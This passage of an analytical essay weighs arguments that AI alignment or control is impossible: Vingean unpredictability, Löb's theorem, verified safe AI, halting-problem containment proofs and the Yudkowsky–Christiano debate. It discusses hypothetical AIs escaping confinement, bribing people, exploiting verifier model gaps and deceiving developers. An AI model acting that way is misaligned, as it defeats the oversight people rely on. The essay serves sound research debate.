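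In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, a reader objects that mutual information is never exactly zero in practice. The reply is that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. Suppose a proxy is within ε of the true utility for every plan. The plan with the highest proxy score is overrated by at most ε, and the best plan is underrated by at most ε, so maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε. If the best plan is worth 100 and ε is 1, the AI will choose a plan worth at least 98, however hard it searches.

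This result contradicts premise 3, because a proxy can be imperfect everywhere and still be safe to maximise. But the proxy has to be accurate for every plan the AI could consider, including plans unlike anything in its training data. Nobody has found a proxy for human values that meets this condition, and testing a proxy on familiar plans wouldn't show that it does.

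## The objection that nobody can guarantee what a smarter agent will do

Even if developers found a proxy that stayed accurate under any amount of optimisation, they wouldn't know what a superintelligence would do to maximise it. According to the fourth universal objection, they therefore couldn't guarantee that the superintelligence would act safely.

### From a rejected story to a proof

The idea began as a problem for novelists, who can't describe a plan that is too clever for them to think of. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge on a story he once tried to write about superhuman intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

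In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the problem from fiction to forecasting. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and thought people would then have to discard their models of the world. He also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, you would have almost two years to plan your escape for every minute they spent considering your requests.

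Yudkowsky explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers therefore had to give up foreseeing its moves to build a program that played better than they did. This inability to foresee a more capable agent's particular actions is called Vingean unpredictability.

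In items 28 to 30 of his list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky applies the idea to safety. People can't think of every option a smarter AI considers, so they can't check them all. The AI's outputs take effect in a world that people only partly understand. An AI that does something far beyond human ability will also have to use facts people don't know, so they can't work out everything its plan would do. He isn't asking for proof or absolute certainty, though.

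The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), which offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions. Yampolskiy repeats the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He also cites Rice's theorem, which limits what any general method can determine about programs, but his proof doesn't use it.

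The proof concerns only predictions that are precise and consistently right, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance. It also ignores how long a prediction takes. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all its calculations on paper, although this would take far too long. Such a method wouldn't help developers much, because they need to know what an AI will do before it does it.

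Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, but that developers can still aim for safer AI. His proof alone doesn't establish that completely safe AI is impossible.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the objection runs:

1. Nobody can predict all the actions of an agent smarter than themselves.
2. To guarantee anything about an agent, you have to be able to predict its actions.
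3. So nobody can guarantee anything about an agent smarter than themselves.

Yampolskiy's proof supports only premise 1. Premise 2 is easy to leave unstated, and chess shows that it is false. A beginner playing a strong chess engine can't predict its next move, but can predict that the engine will win and that its moves will be legal.

You can predict how a game will end without predicting the moves. Arbital explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will make, so you give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks one of the same 20 at random. Your predictions about the next move are identical for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to do much better. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something you missed.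 Your expectations differ because you know that Deep Blue chooses moves because they help it win, and your probabilities for its next move don't include that knowledge.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives a similar example with human players. An amateur would guess the same moves for Kasparov as for a weaker grandmaster, but would still expect Kasparov to win. Predictions like this are also possible outside games. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied physical processes whose details nobody can predict without simulating every step, and found that some of them are still predictable on a larger scale.

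The beginner can predict the win because the engine is trying to win and is good at it. If developers knew that a superintelligence was trying to help people, they could expect a good result without foreseeing how it would achieve it. But if it was trying to do something harmful, they should expect it to succeed. Predicting a good result therefore depends on giving the AI the right aims, which is the problem that alignment schemes are meant to solve. Deep Blue's programmers could also check their prediction by watching it play, and a lost game did no lasting damage.

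### Legal moves and harmless actions

The prediction that every move will be legal doesn't depend on the engine's aims. On a chess website, the server checks each move against the rules and rejects any that break them. The beginner can therefore be sure of seeing only legal moves, even if the engine is faulty, hostile or far smarter than any existing program.

A game server can block every illegal move because the rules define legality exactly and the server can check each move before it takes effect, using only the move and a record of the game so far. Whether an action harms anyone, however, depends on what happens afterwards. For example, a bank could limit an AI to answering "approve" or "decline" to loan applications, and would then know that the AI would never give any other answer. But the bank wouldn't know that the answers were harmless, since wrongly declining a loan could ruin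 a business. A filter that blocked every harmful answer would have to predict the consequences of each one.

Some physical laws limit any agent as strictly as a chess server limits its players to legal moves. Yampolskiy quotes the example that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold using ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. But no law of physics prevents an agent from harming people.

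Developers could restrict an AI's outputs more tightly, but this would make it less useful. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than unrestricted ones, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

A restriction can also have gaps nobody noticed. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) writes that a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board still knows that it won't knock the board over. But he also imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its computer's transistors as a radio, escapes onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. A server can guarantee that a program's moves are legal without guaranteeing that the program can only make moves.

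### Approving a smarter successor

An AI that designs its own successor faces the same problem as its developers. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask in *Vingean Reflection* how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. According to Arbital, the agent has to approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. It needs a general reason to believe that whatever the successor does will be acceptable.

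An agent might take an action only after proving that the action is safe. Suppose it writes its proofs in a formal system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference that includes basic arithmetic, and designs a successor that follows the same rule on a faster computer. The successor will take only actions that it has proved safe in *T*, so to approve it, the agent has to prove in *T* that any action *T* proves safe really is safe. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that *T* can prove this only if it also proves that every action is safe.

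The notation □*P* means "*T* proves *P*". By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*. So *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can prove *P* itself.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself. *L* is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". *T* can carry out the following reasoning:

1. If *T* proves *L*, it also proves that it proves *L*. Combining these two facts gives a proof of *P*. So □*L* → □*P*.
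2. The theorem assumes that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. So □*L* → *P*.
3. This is what *L* states, so *T* has now proved *L*.
4. Since *T* has proved *L*, it can also prove □*L*. Together with step 2, this proves *P*.

Let *P* be "it is safe to drain the reactor's coolant". If the agent could prove that all of *T*'s safety proofs are reliable, it could prove □*P* → *P*, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove *P*. It could likewise prove that any other action is safe, however dangerous. So if the agent's proofs are reliable, it can't approve a successor by proving that all of *T*'s safety proofs are reliable.

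The theorem applies equally to human mathematicians. Someone who works in *T* can't prove in *T* that all its proofs are reliable, yet people still have good reason to believe theorems. They can also check *T* with a stronger system. Standard set theory, for example, proves that every theorem of ordinary arithmetic is true. Developers could likewise use a stronger system to check an AI that reasons in *T*, so the theorem doesn't rule out proving an AI safe. They would have to trust the stronger system without proof, but mathematicians already do that.

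### Getting around Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. One way to avoid the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker system than the agent that built it. With ten systems, each able to prove the next one down reliable, an agent could approve a chain of nine successors, but the last could not approve another. They find technical ways around the obstacle, but these only partly solve the underlying puzzle. They also leave open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions under uncertainty.

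The obstacle may be easier to avoid by using probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. They ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to rewrite itself.

Their first theorem covers an agent that decides in advance how it will respond to every situation. If results depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks, the agent can't achieve more by rewriting itself than by choosing the right behaviour in the first place. But this agent has already planned everything its later self will do, so the theorem doesn't show how to trust a successor whose actions you can't predict.

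An agent that makes one decision at a time is more realistic, but it may have good reason to rewrite itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent twice chooses between a red and a green button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. Suppose it thinks it has an 80% chance of pressing red on the other occasion. Pressing red is then worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 on average, and pressing green only 0.2 × $10 = $2. So it presses red, even though pressing green twice would pay more. It should therefore rewrite itself to press green next time, if it can.

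Demski and colleagues assume that such coordination problems don't arise, and that the agent can change only one of its future choices at a time. They prove that it has no reason to rewrite itself, even if all it knows about its later actions is the rule it will use to choose them. The proof also requires that the agent can rate a later action at least as highly as it would if it knew what the action was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the principle they set out to respect.

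Agents also need a way to reason about calculations they haven't finished. Ordinary probability theory assumes an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real agent does. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, drops this assumption. It lets an agent give a 10% probability to the billionth digit of π being 7 until it has time to calculate the digit. The probabilities don't have to be perfectly consistent, as long as no easy betting strategy can make money against them.

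According to Demski and colleagues, logical induction solves some of the problems of an agent reasoning about itself. But its early beliefs can be almost anything, and it doesn't yet support a good version of the decision theory their theorems use. They call their results preliminary sketches, and think such theorems are still far from yielding much practical advice about AI safety.

### Guaranteed safe AI

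In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to give AI systems something like the chess server's guarantee. Their approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. Developers don't have to predict what the AI will do if the proof covers everything it could do.

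Suppose an AI controls how much electricity flows through two power lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts. According to the world model, each line always carries between 40% and 60% of the total. The verifier can accept any plan that sends up to 166 megawatts, because 60% of 166 is 99.6. Nobody needs to know which plan the AI will choose. But the world model left out storms. If a storm brings down one line while the AI is sending 166 megawatts, the other will be badly overloaded, even though the proof contains no mistake.

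Engineers can add storms to the model, but not hazards they don't know about. This problem has already occurred in software security. A proof that one program can't change another's data usually assumes that the contents of memory change only when a program writes to them. In 2014, researchers showed that on many common memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of memory could change data in neighbouring rows.

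This worry is greater for a superintelligence because, as Yudkowsky argues in item 30, the AI's plan may rely on facts missing from the model. If a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is dangerously wrong, the overall risk could still be about 1%. The risk could be higher if the AI searches for plans that pass the verifier, because the search may favour plans that exploit mistakes in the model. Writing the specification is also difficult, since "harm nobody" is much harder to express in mathematics than "keep each line below 100 megawatts".

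Guarantees are more realistic for software, because people wrote the rules that determine what a program does. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that each change a system makes to itself should carry a proof. We could then prove things about the system even though it can change its own code. Such a proof might show that no future version of the system will delete its activity log, but it couldn't show that the emails the system sends will do no harm.

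## Formal proofs that alignment or control is impossible

Some researchers argue that aligning or controlling a sufficiently capable AI is mathematically impossible. A proof of this would be a stronger universal objection than the other four, because it wouldn't depend on guesses about how persuasive an AI might be or how badly a proxy might fail. Most of these arguments start from a theorem Alan Turing published in 1936 about ordinary computer programs.

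### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can always tell correctly whether any given program will stop on any given input. For example, a program that prints "hello" stops, while one that counts upwards without limit never does.

Turing proved that no such procedure exists. Suppose there were one, called *H*. Someone could then write a program *D* that takes the text of any program and does the following:

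1. Use *H* to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
2. If *H* answers "it stops", run forever.
3. If *H* answers "it runs forever", stop.

When *D* is given its own text, *D* runs forever if *H* answers that *D* stops, and stops if *H* answers that *D* runs forever. *H* is wrong either way, so *H* can't exist. Computer scientists call a question undecidable when no procedure answers it correctly in every case.

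Many individual programs are still easy to understand, like the one that prints "hello", but even a short program can be hard. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can currently prove that the safe will stay shut.

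Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. It covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that runs forever without doing anything visible lacks the property, and a program *Q* has it. To find out whether program *P* stops on input *I*, we can write a new program that runs *P* on *I* with its output hidden and then behaves exactly like *Q*. If *P* stops, the new program has the property. If *P* never stops, the new program does nothing visible and lacks it. So a procedure that could tell whether any given program has the property would solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a *Q* that lacks it.

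### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. The paper calls a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, *Harm*, that determines whether running a given program on a given input would harm anyone.

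The proof then uses a program called *HaltHarm*, which takes a program *T* and an input *I* and runs *T* on *I* in isolation, so that *T* itself can't hurt anyone. If *T* stops, *HaltHarm* then does something harmful. *HaltHarm* therefore harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*. If *Harm* always gave the right answer about *HaltHarm*, it would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

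The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests. Under this definition, a control strategy has to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A strategy that blocked every harmful action but also a few harmless ones wouldn't count as containment, even though it would be very useful to developers.

### A program that never prints the letter X

The same reduction works for a trivial property. We can write a program that runs *T* on *I* with the output hidden and then prints the letter X. It prints X exactly when *T* stops, so no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever prints X.

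No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints X, but we can still know that a program that only prints "hello" never does. The lack of a procedure that works for all programs therefore doesn't imply that nobody can be sure about a particular one. An argument that uses this inference to get from undecidable harm to uncontrollable AI proves too much, because the same inference would imply that nobody can be sure about the "hello" program.

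Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that programs behave correctly, works in safety-critical applications such as train scheduling, but only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a superintelligence couldn't be restricted in this way, because it would have to be able to run any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

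A machine that can run any program can still have provable properties. Imagine a computer that runs whatever program you give it but deletes every X before the output reaches the screen. Nobody has a general method for working out what those programs would have printed, but the screen will never show an X. This is also a problem for *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. The computer is as expressive as any other, yet one important fact about its behaviour is predictable.

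Harm is much harder to delete than a letter, as the bank loan example showed. But the difficulty is in predicting events in the world, and it would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

### AI built from verified parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AI systems that have the right properties from the start. Developers would begin with a few components that provably have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so everything they built would have it too. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) presents a similar choice between restricting what programs can express and accepting that no procedure can judge the behaviour of all of them.

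Melo and colleagues pay particular attention to whether an AI stops. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always stops. If every input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle check the output for all 2^*L* possible inputs, but even 1,000 bits allow about 10³⁰¹ inputs, too many to check in practice. It takes less computation to have a judge program inspect each output during use and replace any unacceptable one with a safe default. AI agents run a network in a loop, which might never end, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

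Some questions about an AI that always stops are still undecidable if its inputs can be any length. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs another program *T* for *n* steps, and prints X if *T* has stopped by then. This program stops on every input, but it prints X on some input exactly when *T* eventually stops, so no procedure can determine for every *T* whether it ever prints X. Developers therefore have to limit the inputs as well as the running time. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting only makes it possible to check an AI's alignment, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

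Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, thinks this escape fails. He agrees that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle. But by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that certifying an AI that can modify itself requires this wider guarantee, because nobody knows which finite system it will become next. He also proves that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its safety status will survive the next modification. He therefore concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

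That conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem concerns every possible starting program, whereas developers need a guarantee only about the one they build. Suppose a program always outputs the same number, each modification raises that number by 1, and the only unsafe output is 7. A program that outputs 6 is safe but its successor isn't, so this kind of modification can destroy safety, as the theorem requires. But it is easy to prove that a program that starts at 8 will always be safe, even though its behaviour never stops changing. The theorem does show that developers can't let an AI make arbitrary changes and rely on a perfect checker to catch the bad ones. They would have to restrict the changes, which might make the AI less capable.

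### What a checker can still guarantee

Pérez-Acle works out what a checker can do when an AI submits programs for approval. If the rule is "never open the safe", the checker can confirm any violation by running the program until the safe opens. But no approval method based on checkable evidence can approve every program that obeys the rule without also approving one that breaks it. If the rule is "answer every request eventually", no method can even confirm every violation, because a program that hasn't answered yet might still do so.

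Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given set of reliable rules will fail to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules certified the program, it would open the safe, and the rules would be wrong. Reliable rules therefore never certify it, and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the rules.

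A time limit makes the question decidable, because the checker can run each program until the limit. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that in every case, because a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

A checker can avoid these problems by rejecting some safe programs. The eBPF verifier, which checks programs before they run inside the core of an operating system, admits only those it can prove safe. This is enough if it admits the programs people need.

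Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to see how often the problem arises by chance. Of those whose behaviour he could establish, 1.6% were unsafe. For the longest programs, with 24 instructions, watching the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and watching 16 steps missed 2.9%. Watching 128 steps missed none, whatever the program's length. But when he wrote a program to defeat each of eight checkers, only the checker that ran its program for the full time limit was right. Random programs are therefore a poor guide to a superintelligence trying to get past its checker. Developers facing one would have more reason to use a strict verifier and accept that it rejects useful programs.

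### Theorems with other assumptions

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) collects many more theorems of this kind. They rest on different assumptions and rule out different things, even when their titles sound alike.

**An accurate AI that people trust.** Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI that never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". They prove that if people trust it to be accurate, it can't be a human-level reasoner, which they define as a system that can solve every problem people can provably solve. Their proof uses a program that asks the AI whether the program will stop. If the AI answers "it stops", the program runs forever; otherwise, it stops. An accurate AI therefore can't answer "it stops". People who trust the AI can conclude from this that the program stops,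 so they have solved a problem that the AI can't. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether a program ever does something harmful.

People would fail this test too. Suppose a mathematician called Ann has one day to predict whether a program will stop. If she answers "it will stop", the program runs forever; otherwise, it stops at the end of the day. Ann can't truthfully give that answer in time, but colleagues who trust her know that the program will stop. By the same definition, Ann isn't a human-level reasoner if she is accurate and trusted. An AI could therefore fall short of the definition and still reason as well as any person, though this doesn't make the theorem false. Panigrahy and Sharan say that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

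*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies a similar construction to an AI that improves itself. It shows that no procedure can certify every real improvement, or always find an improvement among the proposed changes when there is one. This rules out a universal method for self-improvement, but it doesn't prevent an AI from finding and checking particular improvements.

**Training that leaves some bad behaviour.** Wolf (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, assumes that a trained model still has some chance, however small, of behaving badly. Within Wolf's framework, some prompt can then trigger the behaviour, and longer prompts can make it more likely. In a simplified example, a model acts as a malicious character in one conversation in a million. If each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely in a malicious conversation as in a normal one, then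 after eight sentences the odds are 100 to 1 that the model will continue as the malicious character.

This is a problem for training that only makes dangerous behaviour rarer, but the theorem doesn't cover training that removes it completely. Developers can also limit the length of prompts or filter the outputs. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) analyses the limits of filters with bounded computing power.

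**The cost of reaching agreement.** Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, assumes that people and AIs want to cooperate and asks how long they need to agree on what is good. They exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates of how good the outcome is differ by no more than ε. For one person, one AI and one task with *D* possible states, the number of messages they need grows no faster than

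*D* + 1/(ε²δ²)

If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is only 10,000. But a task with 50 yes-or-no facts has 2⁵⁰ possible states, or about a quadrillion, so the first term could make agreement impractical.

The formula for agents with limited computing power gives even larger numbers. In one of Nayebi's examples, the number of steps has about 26 billion digits, even though the task has only one possible state. But two agents who know that there is only one possible state have nothing to disagree about. The formula is an upper bound on the number of steps a very general method needs, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that many. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which no method can beat, but it concerns agreement across an enormous number of different tasks or agents.

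Nayebi expects agreement to be easier when there are fewer tasks, when beliefs have a simple structure, and when an AI trained on human data starts with beliefs close to people's own. Similarly, an employer and a new employee agree on most of what matters without discussing a quadrillion situations, because they share many assumptions and most situations resemble others.

A theoretical limit can even be reassuring. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the best possible trade-off between raising a model's reward and keeping the model close to the original. Best-of-*n* sampling, one of the methods Gao and colleagues tested, comes close to that limit.

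### What computer networks did with an impossibility theorem

In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published a proof that seemed to threaten any system that relies on several computers. These computers often have to reach consensus, for example on whether a bank transfer has gone through. In an asynchronous network, messages can take any amount of time to arrive, so nobody can tell whether a computer has crashed or is just slow. The others may wait forever if they wait for it, but if they go ahead without it, it may turn out to have made a different decision.

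Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if even one computer might crash, no deterministic protocol (one that uses no randomness) can guarantee that the rest will reach the same decision. The computers can start in a state where either decision is still possible. From any such state, some order of delivering messages leads to another such state, so an unlucky order of delivery could postpone the decision forever.

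Researchers got around the theorem by changing its assumptions. In 1983, when the proof had appeared only at a conference, Michael Ben-Or designed a protocol in which computers toss coins when they can't agree. The chance that they never decide is zero. In 1988, Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer avoided randomness by assuming partial synchrony, which can mean that message delays stay within some limit after an unknown time. Their protocols never let working computers make conflicting decisions, however slow the network is, and they reach a decision once delays stay within the limit. Many databases now rely on protocols that likewise guarantee that the computers will never disagree, but give up the guarantee that they will always decide, which the theorem had shown to be unattainable.

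AI developers can respond to Rice's theorem with a similar compromise. They can give up on judging every program correctly and insist only that they never approve an unsafe one. But nobody has defined harm as exactly as the engineers who worked on consensus could define disagreement.

Lynch later said that she and her colleagues worked on such problems by trying to prove a task impossible until they got stuck, then looking for an algorithm that could do it until they got stuck again. She advised against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task might be possible.

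## The 2022 dispute over the list of lethalities

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is the best-known case for pessimism about alignment, and it doesn't rely on an impossibility theorem. It lists 43 "lethalities" and includes his air-conditioner argument about persuasion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. Several researchers replied within three months, and some of their replies amount to the charge that reasoning like his proves too much. Whether that charge succeeds depends on what he was claiming.

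### What the list claims

In Section A, items 1 to 9, Yudkowsky argues that the problem is deadly and that nobody can avoid it. Developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. Building only weak systems doesn't help, since other developers will soon build stronger ones. He concludes that someone has to align an AI powerful enough for a "pivotal act", which would stop anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, although he says he doesn't advocate it.

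Section B, items 10 to 36, covers technical problems. Good behaviour learned in safe conditions may not carry over to dangerous ones. Training an AI on a goal doesn't make it pursue that goal, and nobody can read a network's plans from its numbers. Section C, items 37 to 43, is about the people working on the problem. Yudkowsky thinks AI safety researchers are making no real progress and couldn't recognise progress if they made it. The revised edition on MIRI's website, last updated in May 2025, shortens Section C but keeps the disclaimers from the original preamble.

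In one disclaimer, Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for success. He would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't require provable alignment, perfect agreement with human values or certainty that nobody will die. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. He thinks that developers using existing techniques aren't on course to meet even this standard.

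Another begins, "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He thinks people with that book could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He doesn't claim that any problem on the list would defeat human scientists who had a century and unlimited retries. They have neither, and he thinks either a deadline or a single try would be a terrible threat on its own.

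He compares the missing ideas to a change in how neural networks work. Each artificial neuron passes its input through a function, and early networks mostly used sigmoids, which squash any number into a narrow range. The slope of the standard sigmoid is never more than 1/4. Training sends a correction backwards through the network and multiplies it by this slope at every layer, so after ten layers the slopes alone have shrunk it to less than a millionth of its original size. The ReLU function, max(*x*, 0), has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so for those inputs it doesn't shrink the correction. Although ReLU is much simpler, researchers took decades to adopt it. Yudkowsky expects people to still be using the alignment equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try.

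Because of these disclaimers, a critic can't refute Yudkowsky by showing that some alignment scheme could work. But he isn't always so cautious. In item 24, he calls both basic approaches to alignment "unsolvable", whether the aim is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection or one that lets people correct it or switch it off. His explanation is milder, saying that the first is out of reach "for our first try" and that the second "looks unworkable". A commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* complains that he switches between saying that an approach doesn't obviously solve alignment and saying that it is doomed.

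### Learning before the critical try

Christiano published that post in response to the list two weeks later. It gives 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement, mostly without argument. Christiano agrees that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity and that no current plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of changes.

Christiano's first disagreement is that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. The second would prove too much, because a parachute also has to work the first time a person jumps with it, yet its designers can learn a great deal by dropping dummies.

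Yudkowsky doesn't quite make the second claim. He writes that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. In items 12 and 13, he worries that some problems won't appear in those systems, or will come back after a first fix. His example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If we know nothing about when each problem will appear and guess that this one comes about halfway through the sequence, then about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after AIs have started deceiving their developers.

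Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. They lose if they fail to solve it, no matter what the later problems are, but if they solve it, they can see those problems and work on them too. On this view, the fact that deception would hide other problems adds no difficulty beyond that of solving deception. This assumes that researchers can tell whether they have solved deception, but an AI that has only become better at hiding its deception might look like a success.

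The two also disagree about how suddenly the dangerous systems will arrive. Yudkowsky expects a drastic shift from the conditions in which developers train an AI to those in which it could kill everyone. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as the systems gradually become smarter, so no single step has to be large. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (Kosoy, 2023) treats the two men as representatives of a wider split between "Prosers", on Christiano's side, and "Poets", on Yudkowsky's. The name "Prosers" comes from prosaic alignment, which tries to align AI built with roughly today's methods. Most people in AI companies' safety groups are Prosers.

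A commenter on Kosoy's review combines the two pictures, with AI improving gradually and predictably until it can do research on its own, then jumping to superintelligence unless someone interrupts the process. Anyone who hopes to use AI researchers to solve alignment would have to stop the process when the system can do the research but isn't yet much more capable than people.

Recent experiments support Christiano's view that people can learn from weaker systems. Anthropic's automated researchers and the 2026 study of debate training both reduced failures in systems too weak to kill everyone, and people learned something from the attempts.

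This doesn't settle whether the fixes will last. Engels and colleagues also used weak systems when they found that oversight succeeds less often as the AI gets stronger, so researchers can learn bad news in advance as well as good. But an experiment on a weak system can't directly show that a fix will survive the first critical try, and the new evidence has little bearing on that part of Yudkowsky's claim.

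### Plans that nobody has made yet

In item 42, Yudkowsky writes that every candidate plan fails as soon as he points at the holes in it. Christiano thinks this tells us less than it seems to about whether research will succeed, because a research project needs only one implementation that works, and future researchers can choose the details. He says critics have to engage with this existential quantifier, the claim that at least one working implementation exists. A hole in one implementation shows only that this implementation fails. To predict that the whole project will fail, a critic has to explain why the problem will still be hard to overcome when people know more.

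Yudkowsky's comparison with sigmoids illustrates the point. In the decades before ReLUs, a critic could have examined many deep networks, found that the training signal faded in each, and concluded that deep networks would never work. That conclusion would have been wrong even though the critic had correctly identified the problem in every network.

Christiano also accuses Yudkowsky of treating AIs and people differently. Yudkowsky is willing to assume that a future AI will find some way to cause trouble, even if nobody can say how. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky doesn't assume the same of future researchers looking for solutions.

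Yudkowsky could answer that the researchers who replaced sigmoids had decades and could throw away every network that failed. Christiano's point would refute a claim that alignment is impossible, but Yudkowsky's textbook image already concedes that a working design exists. He doubts that anyone will find it in time, recognise it and use it on the first critical try.

The point does weaken Yudkowsky's case that the field isn't on course, because holes in today's plans are weak evidence about the plans researchers might have in ten years. He needs a reason to think researchers won't improve. He offers one in Section C, where he writes that almost all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. Christiano agrees that many projects avoid the key difficulties. But he thinks that society has put very little effort into alignment so far, and that MIRI's failure to find a formula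 for an AI that accepts being shut down is weak evidence that none exists. Section C rests mostly on Yudkowsky's impressions of the field, which don't seem enough to justify near-certainty of failure.

Christiano adds that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that people survive if any one of them comes true. If five independent hopes each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that a common obstacle defeats all five, and each has a 40% chance if the obstacle doesn't exist. Each hope still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one comes true falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 46%.

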